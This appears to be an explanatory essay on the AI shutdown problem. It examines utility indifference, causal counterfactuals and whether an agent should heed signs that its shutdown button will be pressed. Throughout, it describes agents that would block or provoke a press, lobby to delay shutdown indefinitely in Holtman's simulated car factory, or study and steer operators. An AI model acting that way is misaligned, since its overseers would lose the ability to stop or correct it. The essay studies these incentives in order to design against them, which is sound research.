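# Should an agent ignore events that matter only because they affect its shutdown button?

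## The shutdown button and the tools used to reason about it

The shutdown problem is to design an artificial agent that stops when its operators press a shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, posed it as a small test case for corrigibility in general. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a corrective intervention, even though most goals give an agent some reason to resist correction. Shutdown is the crudest form of correction, and they did not expect anyone to fit such a button to a real machine. They chose it because it makes a vague worry precise enough to write down as a decision problem, in which the agent has one goal before a signal and a different goal after it.

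Researchers disagree about how an agent should treat signs that its shutdown button will probably be pressed, such as an operator's hand moving towards it. If the agent is designed to disregard the button's effects, should it disregard the hand too? Both sides use the same tools to reason about this question.

### Why an ordinary agent interferes with the button

An expected-utility maximiser assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Suppose such an agent gets a utility of 10 if it runs without interruption, and its operators will press the shutdown button with probability one half. Suppose also that the agent can make certain that the press does or doesn't happen, but doing either lowers its utility by 1.

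- If shutdown pays 2, leaving the button alone yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and blocking it yields 10 − 1 = 9.
- If shutdown pays 20, leaving the button alone yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15, and provoking a press yields 20 − 1 = 19.

With these numbers, the agent leaves the button alone only while the utility of shutdown is between 8 and 12. If the penalty for interfering is 0.1 instead of 1, that range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10.2. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent will accept a penalty to make a press less likely if the utility of shutdown is low enough, and to make a press more likely if it is high enough. They regard the high-utility case as potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that people press it.

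A shutdown payoff fixed at exactly 10 stops working when the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins a lottery, it expects far more than 10 from staying on, and the payoff is then too low. Soares and colleagues see little value in adding a penalty for tampering, because the agent still stands to gain from swaying its programmers and so has a reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They want an agent that has no reason to look for such methods.

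### Two goals and five requirements

Call the agent's normal utility Ua and its shutdown utility Ub. Ua might reward making paperclips, and Ub might reward switching off safely. (Soares and colleagues write UN and US for the same pair; the shorter names come from Jessica Taylor's forum post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*.) Writing down a good Ub is hard in its own right. An agent halfway through putting up a building could endanger people nearby if it dropped control of its machinery at once, while dismantling the work first might keep parts of the agent running for days. Soares and colleagues set that difficulty aside, assume that the programmers have both functions, and ask how to combine them into a single utility function U. They list five requirements:

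1. U gives the agent reason to shut down after a press.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises Ua.

They knew of no U that satisfies all five. None of the five specifies what an agent should do when it learns that a press has become likely.

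Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, shows that the difficulty does not depend on the agent being an expected-utility maximiser. In his first theorem, under six conditions that include transitive preferences and planning at least one step ahead, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will reliably try to cause one. The second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such preferences. For example, an agent whose goal is to discover facts might face short and long runs that each yield between 0 and 5 facts. If it prefers more facts to fewer within each length, and its preferences are transitive and leave no pair of options unranked, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairings of a short run with a long one. The third theorem concerns patience. In Thornley's example, an agent patient enough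 to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first will give up the 50 to stop a shutdown at the second step, and a more patient agent will give up more.

To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, designers have to make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley points to an existing proposal, utility indifference, which violates the condition that an agent's preference between two options should not depend on which other options it has.

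### Compensating the agent for a press

Utility indifference is the name for designs that adjust the utility function so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a press. The idea goes back to Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, who pictured a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would simply go after the detonator, or the person. Armstrong's proposal was to pick out a chance event X on which the detonation depends and to alter the AI's utility function u at that point only. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to X. Where X happens, subtract the average utility of the worlds with X and add the average utility of the worlds without it:

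v = u − U(worlds with X) + U(worlds without X)

Everywhere else v equals u. The average is now the same whether or not X happens, so the AI has no reason to make X more or less likely. The programmers can make this change without understanding u, which was much of its appeal.

The 2010 formula deals with one utility function. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extended it to an agent that switches from one function to another, and Soares and colleagues put a variant into a model with three steps: the agent acts, observes whether a press has occurred, and acts again. Write a for the first action and E for an expected value. The agent then receives

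- without a press: Ua
- with a press: Ub + f(a), where f(a) = E[Ua | no press; a] − E[Ub | press; a]

The first term of f(a) adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second term subtracts the utility it expects from shutdown, which removes its reason to cause a press.

The agent that expects 10 from normal running and 2 from shutdown now gets a compensation of 8 if the button is pressed, so a press and no press are each worth 10 to it. If it gives up 1 to change the chance of a press from 50 per cent to either 10 or 90 per cent, both outcomes fall to 9, so it only loses by interfering. A lottery win no longer upsets the balance either, because if normal running comes to be worth 1,000, the compensation rises to 998. Since f(a) depends only on what the agent did before the press, it adds the same amount to every option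 afterwards, which leaves the agent free to do whatever is best by Ub. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, later restated the compensation for agents that maximise a reward signal, calling it a "corrective reward" that the agent receives just after the switch.

The compensation also affects behaviour before the press. Both branches are worth E[Ua | no press; a], so the action as a whole is too. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent chooses its first action exactly as a Ua maximiser would if it believed that the button would not be pressed. Armstrong stressed that indifference changes the agent's values but not its beliefs, so it can predict a press accurately while choosing as if none were possible. But the formula depends on what "no press" means, and the phrase can be read in two ways.

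### Conditioning on a press and setting it from outside

In a causal graph of the shutdown problem, one arrow runs from the precursor (such as the operator's moving hand, or a coin toss that decides whether the operator will press) to the button, and another runs from the button to the outcome. No arrow runs directly from the precursor to the outcome, because the precursor affects Ua and Ub only through the press. The agent's action has an arrow to the outcome, because the agent's work produces results, and an arrow to the button, because the agent could jam it or persuade the operator. The press therefore has two possible causes, the precursor and the agent's action.

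Conditioning on a press means keeping every arrow in place and considering only the worlds in which a press occurs. Suppose the hand moves half the time, and a press follows 90 per cent of the time when it moves and 10 per cent of the time when it does not. The hand moved in 90 per cent of the worlds with a press, so a press is evidence about its causes. The causes are also evidence about the press, so an agent that sees the hand move should raise its estimate of a press from 50 to 90 per cent.

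The causal counterfactual do(press), by contrast, describes the world as it would be if something outside the graph set the button. Computing it means erasing all the arrows that lead into the button, setting the button to pressed, and working out the consequences. The hand now moved in 50 per cent of the worlds, the same share as before, because the press no longer depends on the hand. For the same reason, seeing the hand gives no information about the button in this calculation. A comment under the forum post *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalises an idea of Chris Olah's, makes the point that a precursor does not count as evidence about a press in the counterfactual world.

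The erasure also removes the arrow from the agent's action to the button. An agent that judges its options by do(no press) gets no credit for jamming the button, because the calculation keeps the button unpressed whatever the agent does. The direct effects of its action on the outcome still count in full. Conditioning leaves the arrow in place, so the agent has some room for what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. It can arrange for bad outcomes to coincide with a press, which excludes them from the no-press worlds it uses to judge its plans. They suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but left the question to future work.

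In *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, Taylor gives do(press) a physical stand-in. A hidden three-sided die lands before anyone touches the button. On one very improbable result a mechanism holds the button up, on another equally improbable result a mechanism pushes it down, and on the third the button responds to force in the usual way. The agent's utility function counts only the two improbable results, which amounts to maximising

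q × E[Ua | do(no press)] + (1 − q) × E[Ub | do(press)]

where q is a constant between 0 and 1. In the worlds that count, pushing or shielding the button achieves nothing, so the agent has no reason to do either. In those same worlds, people's intention to press has no connection with whether the button goes down. With q at one half, the agent works towards the average of its two goals until the moment at which a press can occur, then looks at the button and pursues whichever goal applies. With q very close to 1, the formula gives a variant of utility indifference.

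The two readings agree for some events. Armstrong's 2010 report recommends that X be something like a quantum measurement, which has a constant probability and is independent of everything that came before. No causal arrows lead into such an event, so there are none to erase, and conditioning on it gives the same answer as setting it from outside. The answers can differ for a button that people press for reasons, because those reasons leave traces that an agent can see beforehand.

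### Ignoring, heeding and influencing

A precursor is an event that makes a press of the shutdown button more or less likely and matters to the agent's goals only through that press. A fire in the building is not a precursor because it burns the agent's work, even though it may well also prompt the operators to press the button.

Ignoring a precursor means acting the same way whatever it shows. Heeding it means changing one's plans because it has changed the probability of a press. Both words describe only the agent's behaviour, so an agent that puts the chance of a press at 90 per cent still ignores the hand if it acts exactly as it would have if the hand had never moved.

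Influencing means acting in order to make a press more or less likely. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if, after any given history, its probability is the same under every policy the agent could follow. A button that the agent can jam is riggable, so influence is possible. The definition of influencing has to include the agent's purpose, because many innocent actions change the probability of a press as a side effect. For example, Soares and colleagues mention an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible, which helps convince its programmers that it is corrigible itself. This makes a press less likely, but nobody would call it manipulation.

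Heeding a precursor and influencing the press use different arrows in the graph. An agent heeds a precursor when what it sees changes its action, and the new action may affect only the outcome. It influences the press through the arrow from its action to the button. Suppose an agent is operating a crane when the operator's hand starts to move. If the agent lowers the load to the ground so that a press will do no damage, it heeds the warning, but it doesn't change how likely the press is, provided the operator isn't watching the crane. If it flashes a false all-clear so that the operator draws back, it both heeds the warning and influences the press. If it keeps lifting as it would have if the hand had not moved, it ignores the warning. An agent that locks the control room every morning, whatever it has seen, influences the press while ignoring every precursor.

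## The coin, the button and the disagreement

The disagreement about precursors began in the comments under *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, the post in which Jessica Taylor formalised Chris Olah's idea. The post opens with an agent that earns a reward computed by a program and could raise that reward by rewriting the program. Olah and Taylor wanted to give the agent a goal of the form "maximise utility, but ignore whatever your action does through this one channel". The agent would then work for its reward and have no incentive to touch the program. If the channel is a shutdown button, the same goal should give the agent no incentive to touch the button.

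### An objective that leaves out one channel

The formal version uses B for the state of the channel, C for the final outcome and U(C) for the utility of that outcome. For a shutdown button, U scores the outcome by Ua if no press occurs and by Ub if one does. The post defines the objective for single actions, and an update in the comments extends it to policies. A policy is a complete plan that specifies what the agent does after each thing it might observe, and it may include randomising. The objective is

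v_π(π′) = Σ_b P(B = b | π) × E[U(C) | do(b), π′]

Here π is the policy the agent actually follows and π′ is an alternative it is considering. The formula has two parts:

- P(B = b | π) is the probability of each state of the button, given that the agent follows π. With one button and one chance to press it, b is either "pressed" or "not pressed", so the sum has two terms.
- E[U(C) | do(b), π′] is the utility the agent would expect from the alternative if something outside the graph set the button to b.

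The agent's actual policy therefore determines the weights, and the alternative policy π′ determines the payoffs. If π′ includes jamming the button, that can't change the weights, because π′ does not appear in them, and do(b) prevents it from improving the payoffs.

A policy π is optimal if no alternative scores higher than π when the weights come from π. In game theory, such a policy is called a best response to itself. One comment illustrates the condition with a game in which the agent outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees the output and then picks 0 or 1, and the agent gets a utility of 1 if the two numbers differ. The opponent always copies the agent, so the agent always gets 0. Always outputting 0 fails the condition because outputting 1 would score higher with the opponent's choice fixed at 0, and always outputting 1 fails for the same reason. The only policy that passes chooses 0 or 1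 with equal probability, because the weights are then equal and every alternative scores 0.5. The agent's actual utility is still 0, so a high score on this objective does not guarantee a good result.

Taylor shows that an optimal distribution over actions always exists if the agent may randomise, but she expects it to be hard to compute in practice. The only solution to her four-action shutdown game is a randomised one.

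*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* compares this objective with a simpler one. The simpler objective replaces the probability of a press given the agent's action and its evidence with the probability given the evidence alone, so the action no longer affects it. But a press usually depends on what the agent does, so the designers have to assume some pattern of behaviour to calculate that probability. According to a comment under the note, if the assumed behaviour is random, and random behaviour never provokes anyone to press the button, the agent will be confident that no press is coming and will put no effort into checking the button. Taylor's condition avoids this mistake because its weights come from the agent's real policy.

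### The coin example

A commenter under Taylor's post then described a game in which the objective produces a strange result. The agent sees a fair coin land and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and afterwards the button is pressed if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth α if the button is pressed, a staple is worth β if it is not, and every other result is worth 0. In the earlier notation, Ua rewards staples and Ub rewards paperclips. Making paperclips is an odd shutdown goal, but any two goals that call for different preparations would illustrate the same point.

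The coin is a pure precursor, since it affects the payoffs only through whether the button is pressed. The agent can't influence the press, because neither product affects the button.

With α = 3 and β = 2, the four policies that don't randomise come out as follows.

| Policy | Score on Taylor's objective | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always make a paperclip | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always make a staple | 1 | 1 |
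| Follow the coin (paperclip on heads, staple on tails) | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Do the opposite (staple on heads, paperclip on tails) | 1.25 | 0 |

Following the coin produces the right item every time, but the objective ranks it below always making a paperclip, which is worthless whenever the coin lands tails. The objective also gives following the coin the same score as doing the opposite, which always produces a worthless item.

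The best-response condition doesn't help here. The probability of a press is one half under every policy, so the weights never change, and always making a paperclip is the best response to every policy, including itself. The commenter's general result is that the agent always makes the item with the larger payoff if the two payoffs differ, and that all policies tie if the payoffs are equal. In a tie, the agent may follow the coin but has no reason to.

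An agent that follows the coin earns (α + β)/2 on average, and one that always makes the more valuable item earns half the larger payoff. Ignoring the coin therefore loses half the smaller payoff, which is 1 in this example. If a paperclip were worth 100 and a staple 1, the agent would earn 50 instead of 50.5, a loss of about 1%. An agent loses a lot by ignoring a precursor when both goals matter a good deal and no single action serves both.

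### How the counterfactual removes the coin

The score of 1.25 comes from erasing the arrow between the coin and the button. In the real game, the button is pressed exactly when the coin lands heads. Under do(press), the button is down but the coin still lands heads only half the time, so an agent that follows the coin makes a paperclip worth 3 in half the cases and a useless staple in the other half, for an average of 1.5. Under do(no press), it makes a useless paperclip half the time and a staple worth 2 half the time, for an average of 1. The objective weights these two averages equally, which gives 1.25.

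Half of that weight falls on two combinations that never occur: tails with a press and heads without one. In these, following the coin earns nothing and doing the opposite earns the full payoff, so the two policies tie. The score depends only on how often the agent makes a paperclip, not on when. If it makes one in a fraction m of cases, its score is 1 + m/2, so it scores highest by always making paperclips.

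Conditioning on whether the button is pressed gives the policy's true expected utility, 2.5. In the worlds where a press actually occurs, the coin always landed heads, and following it earns 3. In the worlds without a press, following it earns 2, so the average is 2.5. The agent's action has no arrow to the button in this game, so the whole difference between 1.25 and 2.5 comes from erasing the arrow from the coin to the button.

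The coin could also have affected the calculation through the weights. P(B = b | π) is calculated for the whole policy before the toss, so it stays at one half even after the agent sees heads. The simpler objective in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* uses the probability of a press given the evidence so far. In the coin game, that probability rises to 1 after heads and falls to 0 after tails, and the agent makes the right item each time. So a counterfactual makes the agent ignore the coin only if the weights also don't depend on what the agent sees. A commenter on the note favors updated weights because the agent would watch the button more closely when a press seemed near, but doubts that the agent would want to keep updating them.

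Most precursors are less reliable than this coin. The operator's hand, in the earlier example, predicts the press correctly only 90 per cent of the time. The overall probability of a press is still one half, so every score on Taylor's objective stays the same and the agent still makes only paperclips. An agent that made a paperclip when the hand moved and a staple when it didn't would average 2.25, against 1.5 for paperclips alone. But a weak sign may not be worth acting on. With these payoffs, a paperclip is better whenever the chance of a press is above 40 per cent, so a sign that lowers it from 50 to 45 per cent shouldn't change what the agent makes.

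Taylor reached a related diagnosis in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. She traces both problems to the odd beliefs that an agent reasoning with these counterfactuals has about how button presses correlate with people's intentions and behaviour. She adds that both problems also affect the causal version of the channel-ignoring objective.

### The exchange in the comments

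The commenter who posed the coin game presented the result as a defect, since we would like the agent to follow the coin. Someone replied that the agent should ignore the coin, because the coin matters only through its effect on the button and we want the agent to ignore effects that pass through the button. On this view, the agent that makes only paperclips is doing what its designers asked for.

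Whether the argument works depends on whose effects the agent is meant to ignore. The goal that *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* states in words is about the effect of the agent's own action through the channel. The coin's effect on the button is separate, because the agent did not toss the coin. The argument therefore tells the agent to ignore the coin only if the agent should ignore everything that reaches the outcome through the button, not just its own effects. The formula doesn't show which was intended, because do(b) removes both the arrow from the action to the button and the arrow from the coin to the button.

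The answer to this reply was that the coin game shows that the objective fails a further requirement for the shutdown problem, beyond the five that Soares and colleagues had listed. Under this requirement, the agent should be able to update on events that correlate with the channel, and react to them, without trying to influence the channel. This was not a claim that the objective fails at its own task.

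To motivate the requirement, the comment describes two changes to the paperclip game. In one, people visibly reach for the button several turns before they press it. In the other, their decision depends partly on chance and partly on what happens around them, such as lightning striking the agent or the agent making far too many paperclips. In both cases the agent could see a shutdown coming early enough to limit the damage. The comment describes a well-built agent as one that notices signs of an approaching shutdown, infers that its goal is probably wrong, and immediately starts a safe shutdown procedure to avoid further harm. According to the comment, the existing formalisations don't produce this behaviour.

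An operator who reaches for the button has usually seen something wrong, which gives the imagined agent a reason to react that the coin game leaves out. When the coin lands heads, the agent in the game learns that paperclips are about to become valuable, but nothing about whether staples were a mistake. The game therefore tests only whether an agent prepares for a change of goal, and an agent could pass without ever treating a warning as evidence against its present goal.

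The comment does not claim that anyone can meet the further requirement. It says that if no robust solution is possible, that would be worth discovering, and it reports that Taylor had mentioned a version that reacts to precursors but is not reflectively consistent. Everyone in the exchange accepted the calculation, and nobody defended an agent that interferes with its button. They disagreed about whether an agent that ignores the coin needs fixing.

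### Four kinds of agent

The coin game can't show whether an agent that heeds warnings would also interfere with its button. The agent can't affect the press, so even an ordinary expected-utility maximiser follows the coin and earns 2.5. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* suggests testing for interference by offering the agent chances to spend resources on causing or preventing a press, which the agent we want would turn down.

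Suppose that after seeing the coin, the agent can give up 0.5 to set the button up or down itself. Four kinds of agent now behave differently.

- The no-press planner chooses whatever is best by Ua on the assumption that no press will come. It always makes a staple. It also refuses the offer, since it plans with the button up in any case and paying would gain it nothing. The compensated agent that Soares and colleagues describe plans this way before a press.
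- The fixed-weight planner prepares for both a press and no press, and gives each a weight that doesn't change with what it sees. With equal weights it always makes a paperclip. It refuses the offer too, because in each of its two calculations the button's state is already settled.
- The heeding agent uses the coin to predict the press and makes the item that will be worth something, but refuses the offer.
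- The ordinary maximiser also follows the coin when that is the best it can do. After tails, however, it pays 0.5, pushes the button down and makes a paperclip, which leaves it with 2.5 instead of the 2 it would get from a staple.

| Agent | After heads | After tails | Pays to set the button? | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-press planner | Staple | Staple | No | 1 |
| Fixed-weight planner (equal weights) | Paperclip | Paperclip | No | 1.5 |
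| Heeding agent | Paperclip | Staple | No | 2.5 |
| Ordinary maximiser | Paperclip | Paperclip | After tails | 2.75 |

The no-press planner and the fixed-weight planner both ignore the coin, but the fixed-weight planner is better prepared for a press. Suppose the agent could also make a clamp worth 1.8 whether or not a press occurs. The no-press planner would still make staples, because it values a staple at 2. The fixed-weight planner would switch to clamps, because 1.8 is more than the 1.5 it expects from paperclips. In the crane example, a fixed-weight planner might carry every load close to the ground all day so that a sudden stop would do little harm. A no-press planner would lift at full height all day, and a heeding agent would do so until the hand moved.

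How well the fixed-weight planner prepares depends on its weights. If the coin game has no clamps and the weight on "no press" is above 0.6, the planner makes staples every time, like the no-press planner. Taylor's channel-ignoring agent counts as a fixed-weight planner in this game. Its weights depend on its policy, and a policy that provoked more presses would put more weight on a press, but nothing the agent observes while following the policy changes the weights.

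The heeding agent is the only one of the four without a formula. The exchange specified how it should behave but not what it should maximise, and its behaviour in the coin game shows why that is hard to supply. After heads, it makes a paperclip because a press is coming and a paperclip will be worth 3. After tails, it settles for a staple worth 2, although giving up 0.5 would have got it the press and the paperclip. An agent that maximised U would accept any such offer that required giving up less than 1. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* concludes from refusals of this kind that the agent's choices must reveal incomplete preferences, meaning that it doesn't rank some pairs of options against each other.

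## The case for ignoring the causes of a press

The reply that the agent should ignore the coin is a short argument, and it applies to any precursor:

1. A precursor affects the agent's goals only through the shutdown button.
2. The agent should disregard whatever reaches its goals through the button.
3. So the agent should disregard the precursor.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 1 is true by the definition of a precursor, so an opponent has to reject premise 2. The most obvious way is to limit that premise to the effects of the agent's own actions.

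The argument rules out only using signs of a coming press to prepare for it. An operator might reach for the button because the crane's cable has started to fray. The fraying cable threatens the load whether or not anyone presses the button, so the operator's reach is evidence about something that directly affects Ua. The agent can inspect the cable and still ignore the reach as a sign of its own shutdown.

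Since the two sides disagree about premise 2, defenders of ignoring the causes of a press need a separate reason to accept its broad form, and the main one is safety.

### What an agent would pay for a forecast

An agent that acts on forecasts of a press benefits from better forecasts. In the coin game, the heeding agent earns 2.5 if it sees the coin and 1.5 if it doesn't, so it would give up as much as 1 to see the coin. The no-press planner and the fixed-weight planner would give up nothing, because they make the same item either way.

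When people press a button for reasons, an agent can forecast the press better by studying them. It could read their messages, track their moods and find out what alarms them. It would need the same knowledge to steer them. An agent that heeds precursors but is truly indifferent to the press won't use the knowledge to steer anyone, but it will still have collected it, so its designers depend on the indifference never failing. An agent that ignores precursors has no button-related reason to study anyone.

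### A walk across London

An example from an online discussion of the shutdown problem shows how compensation makes an agent completely indifferent to the press. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice, elsewhere in the city, carries a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob's destination changes to St Paul's Cathedral. A device then calculates how long he would need to reach each place from where he is, and adjusts his pay so that he expects the same total as before. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

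Bob can also take a detour that passes closer to the cathedral. It adds 1 minute to his walk in any case and saves him 15 if Alice presses. Suppose he sets out two hours before midnight, the direct walk to the bridge takes 30 minutes, and Alice has an even chance of pressing after 10 minutes.

| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to the bridge, without a press | 30 | 31 |
| Minutes to the cathedral, with a press | 40 | 26 |
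| Average journey in minutes | 35 | 28.5 |
| Adjustment to Bob's pay after a press | +£10 | −£5 |
| Bob's pay, without a press | £90 | £89 |
| Bob's pay, with a press | £90 | £89 |

The detour would shorten the journey by 6.5 minutes on average, but Bob refuses it because it costs him £1 whether or not Alice presses. A higher chance of a press doesn't change his decision. If he sees Alice's thumb over the button and puts the chance of a press at 99 per cent, the detour would save 13.85 minutes on average, but he still walks straight towards the bridge.

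He also leaves Alice alone. Stealing the transmitter or following her to find out what she intends would take time and gain him nothing. The adjustment that stops him from interfering also makes knowing her intentions useless to him. His refusal to find out hurts whoever wants him at the right place quickly.

The device calculates the adjustment from Bob's actual position at the moment of the press. The compensation that Soares and colleagues studied instead used an average over the worlds without a press, so an agent could manage the news by arranging for a press to follow bad luck. Bob can't escape bad luck this way. If heavy traffic delays him, his prospects of reaching the bridge get worse, and a press at that point would preserve those worse prospects. The device needs no special foresight, since a written rule could fix every possible adjustment in advance.

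### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) built the same kind of compensation into a simulated agent that can influence the press. The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps and can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric cars in each. A petrol car is worth 2 points to the agent before the press and −2 after it, while an electric car is always worth 1. If the agent doesn't interfere, the people in the simulation press the button at the end of step 6 to stop petrol production. The agent can build one fewer car in a step and use the effort to lobby for an earlier or later press. It has a perfect model of its world, so it finds the best plan available.

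Without compensation, the agent lobbies for delay at every level of lobbying power above zero. When one round of lobbying delays the press by two steps, the agent lobbies in step 6 and every second step after that, so the press never happens. With compensation, it doesn't lobby at all. At each of the five levels Holtman compares, it builds petrol cars for six steps, then switches to electric cars when the people press the button.

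He also tried to remove the incentive by changing the reward for electric cars after the press. The agent stopped lobbying when the reward was exactly 2, but it lobbied for a later press at 1.5 and an earlier one at 2.5. With the compensation, nobody has to find this balance in advance, because the agent calculates it when the press occurs.

The simulated agent knows the exact step in which the button will be pressed, but it doesn't use this knowledge when deciding whether to invest. In one test, it can stop work for one step to improve the production line, which will then turn out 20 petrol cars per step instead of 10. It accepts this offer in step 3 and also in step 6, just before the press, although it will never build a petrol car on the improved line. Holtman suggests thinking of the compensation as creating a virtual universe in which the agent gets to use the line.

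In another test, the agent can improve electric production in step 3. It declines if the improvement would raise output from 10 electric cars to 20, even though it is about to build only electric cars. It accepts if output would rise to 25, because 25 electric cars earn more than 10 petrol cars even if the button is never pressed.

Holtman points out that this agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of the press, which affects its actions in some unusual cases, so it would be too simple to say the agent believes that no press will come. In an online discussion of the design, he added that if the agent notices that people may be planning a press, it has no reason to investigate the values or emotions behind their plans. He described the agent as a non-learner on certain topics and called this a side effect of making it corrigible. The normal goal could still give it some other reason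 to investigate, but that would not restore the incentive to lobby.

The safety argument is limited because ignoring precursors removes only the reasons that depend on the button for an agent to study and influence people. A factory agent also has commercial reasons to do so, because people buy its cars. Holtman imagines it founding and subsidising a hobby club whose members build petrol engines for its cars.

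### Two kinds of correction

Holtman contrasts his design with agents that learn what people want and accept feedback that overrules their earlier instructions. In the online discussion, he called the two properties button-corrigibility and preference-learner-corrigibility. A button-corrigible agent lets people replace its goal by a fixed procedure, such as pressing a button, and doesn't manipulate their choice of whether to use it. A preference-learner-corrigible agent keeps improving its understanding of what people want. The main danger with such an agent is that its understanding drifts away from human values, or that it manipulates people into giving feedback that is easy to satisfy. Holtman wants agents to have both properties, so that the button still works if the learning goes wrong.

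Defenders of ignoring the causes of a press can use this distinction to answer part of the case for heeding them. The agent imagined in the comments under Taylor's post sees someone reach for the button and infers that its goal is probably wrong. That inference is preference learning, so a defender can leave it to the part of the agent that learns and keep it out of the button mechanism.

But the combined agent would then have a reason to study its operators, so the designers would have to make the learning part safe on its own. The distinction also doesn't settle the coin game, because the coin has nothing to do with what people want.

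### Preparing without watching for warnings

An agent can prepare for a press even if it ignores warnings. Soares and colleagues listed five requirements, and Holtman adds that the agent should maintain the equipment it will need for its shutdown goal. In his test, a physical process will, in step 10, destroy the factory's ability to build electric cars. The agent can prevent this in step 3 by giving up one car. The compensated agent doesn't do this, and after the press it builds electric cars for three steps and then stands idle.

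Holtman's remedy subtracts 10,000 from the reward whenever the agent could no longer achieve a shutdown utility of at least 5. With this penalty, the agent pays for the protection and still doesn't lobby. The penalty doesn't depend on when the press comes, so the agent has no use for a forecast. But the penalty guarantees only a minimum, and an agent that has met it does nothing more to prepare.

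A fixed weight on the shutdown goal produces more preparation. In an online discussion of the paper by Soares and colleagues, one participant proposed an agent that plans as if it will shut down with a constant probability p, whatever it sees. It receives

- without a press: (1 − p) × Ua + p × the best Ub it could have achieved
- with a press: p × Ub + (1 − p) × the best Ua it could have achieved

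After the agent has seen whether a press occurred, its last action can change only one term in the line that applies, so it pursues Ua without a press and Ub with one. Before that, it expects to pursue whichever goal applies as well as it can. Both lines therefore have the same total, (1 − p) times the best Ua plus p times the best Ub, and the agent has no reason to prefer either line. Its first action still has to leave good options open under both goals, because both count towards the total.

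Bob would behave differently under this rule. The detour saves 15p − 1 minutes on average, so if the designers set p above one fifteenth, or about 7 per cent, he takes it every day, including days when Alice has left her transmitter at home. If they set p below that, he never takes it, even when he can see her thumb on the button.

Soares agreed in his reply that the agent should plan as if the chance of a press were fixed and independent of what the programmers do. He suggested achieving this with causal counterfactuals:

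- without a press: Ua + E[Ub | do(press)]
- with a press: Ub + E[Ua | do(no press)]

This version has no p, because the designers can get the same result by rescaling a utility function. Doubling Ub has the same effect as making shutdown twice as likely in the agent's planning. Soares thought the formula seemed to meet all the paper's requirements but said he was not yet confident in it. Participants in the discussion soon found a bet that such an agent would wrongly accept.

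A later online proposal uses a causal graph to get a similar rule. In its example, a machine with a stop button has to fill a cauldron. If the designers cut the arrows into the button and set it to "not pressed", the machine fills the cauldron and leaves the button alone. But if the button's circuit breaker is broken, the machine has no reason to repair it. The proposal therefore sets the button to "pressed" with a probability of one half, so that the machine will give up a little to have a working button.

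The proposal also gives the rule as a utility function, which divides Ub by the probability of a press and Ua by the probability of no press. The average then becomes

E[Ua | no press] + E[Ub | press]

If the operator's hand moves and the chance of a press rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the machine multiplies and divides the value of its shutdown goal by 0.9. The probabilities cancel out, so both goals keep the same weight as before. The proposal's author accepted that the machine would ignore a hand moving towards the button and switch off only when someone pressed it. The machine also has no strong reason to avoid pressing the button by accident, so it might step on a button left on the floor. The author later withdrew the proposal because the machine would make the wrong side bets about the press.

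### Weights on every possible time of shutdown

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, extends fixed weights from a single press to every time at which a shutdown might come. He calls a possible life of the agent, up to its shutdown, a trajectory. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories" and has two parts:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
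- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Here, an agent with no preference between two options chooses between them at random, which raises the worry that it would resist shutdown at random. Thornley answers that a competent agent never chooses between one certain length and another, because it gives every length some probability whatever it does. Resisting shutdown and allowing it are therefore both gambles over the same set of lengths. With some further conditions, POST implies a rule for choosing between such gambles, which he calls Neutrality+.

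Write u_i(X) for the utility that the agent expects from option X if shutdown comes at time i. An ordinary maximiser multiplies each u_i(X) by the probability of shutdown at that time and adds up the results. Under Neutrality+, the agent adds up the utilities alone and picks the option with the largest sum:

Σ_i u_i(X)

In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants paperclips can allow or resist an early shutdown. If it allows one, it has a 0.9 probability of being shut down early with 1 paperclip and a 0.1 probability of being shut down later with 3. If it resists, it has a 0.1 probability of being shut down early with none and a 0.9 probability of being shut down later with 2. Allowing yields 1.2 paperclips on average and resisting yields 1.8, so an ordinary maximiser resists. But for each time of shutdown, allowing yields one more paperclip than resisting. An agent that gives both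 times equal weight therefore compares a sum of 4 for allowing with 2 for resisting, and allows the shutdown.

#### What replaces the probabilities

With the probabilities gone, the relative scale of the utility functions determines how much each time of shutdown counts. The designers set this scale by training the agent to be indifferent between certain gambles. For example, one gamble might give an even chance of a short life with an extra dollar or a long life without one, while the other puts the extra dollar in the long life instead. If the agent is indifferent between the two, a dollar counts equally in both lives.

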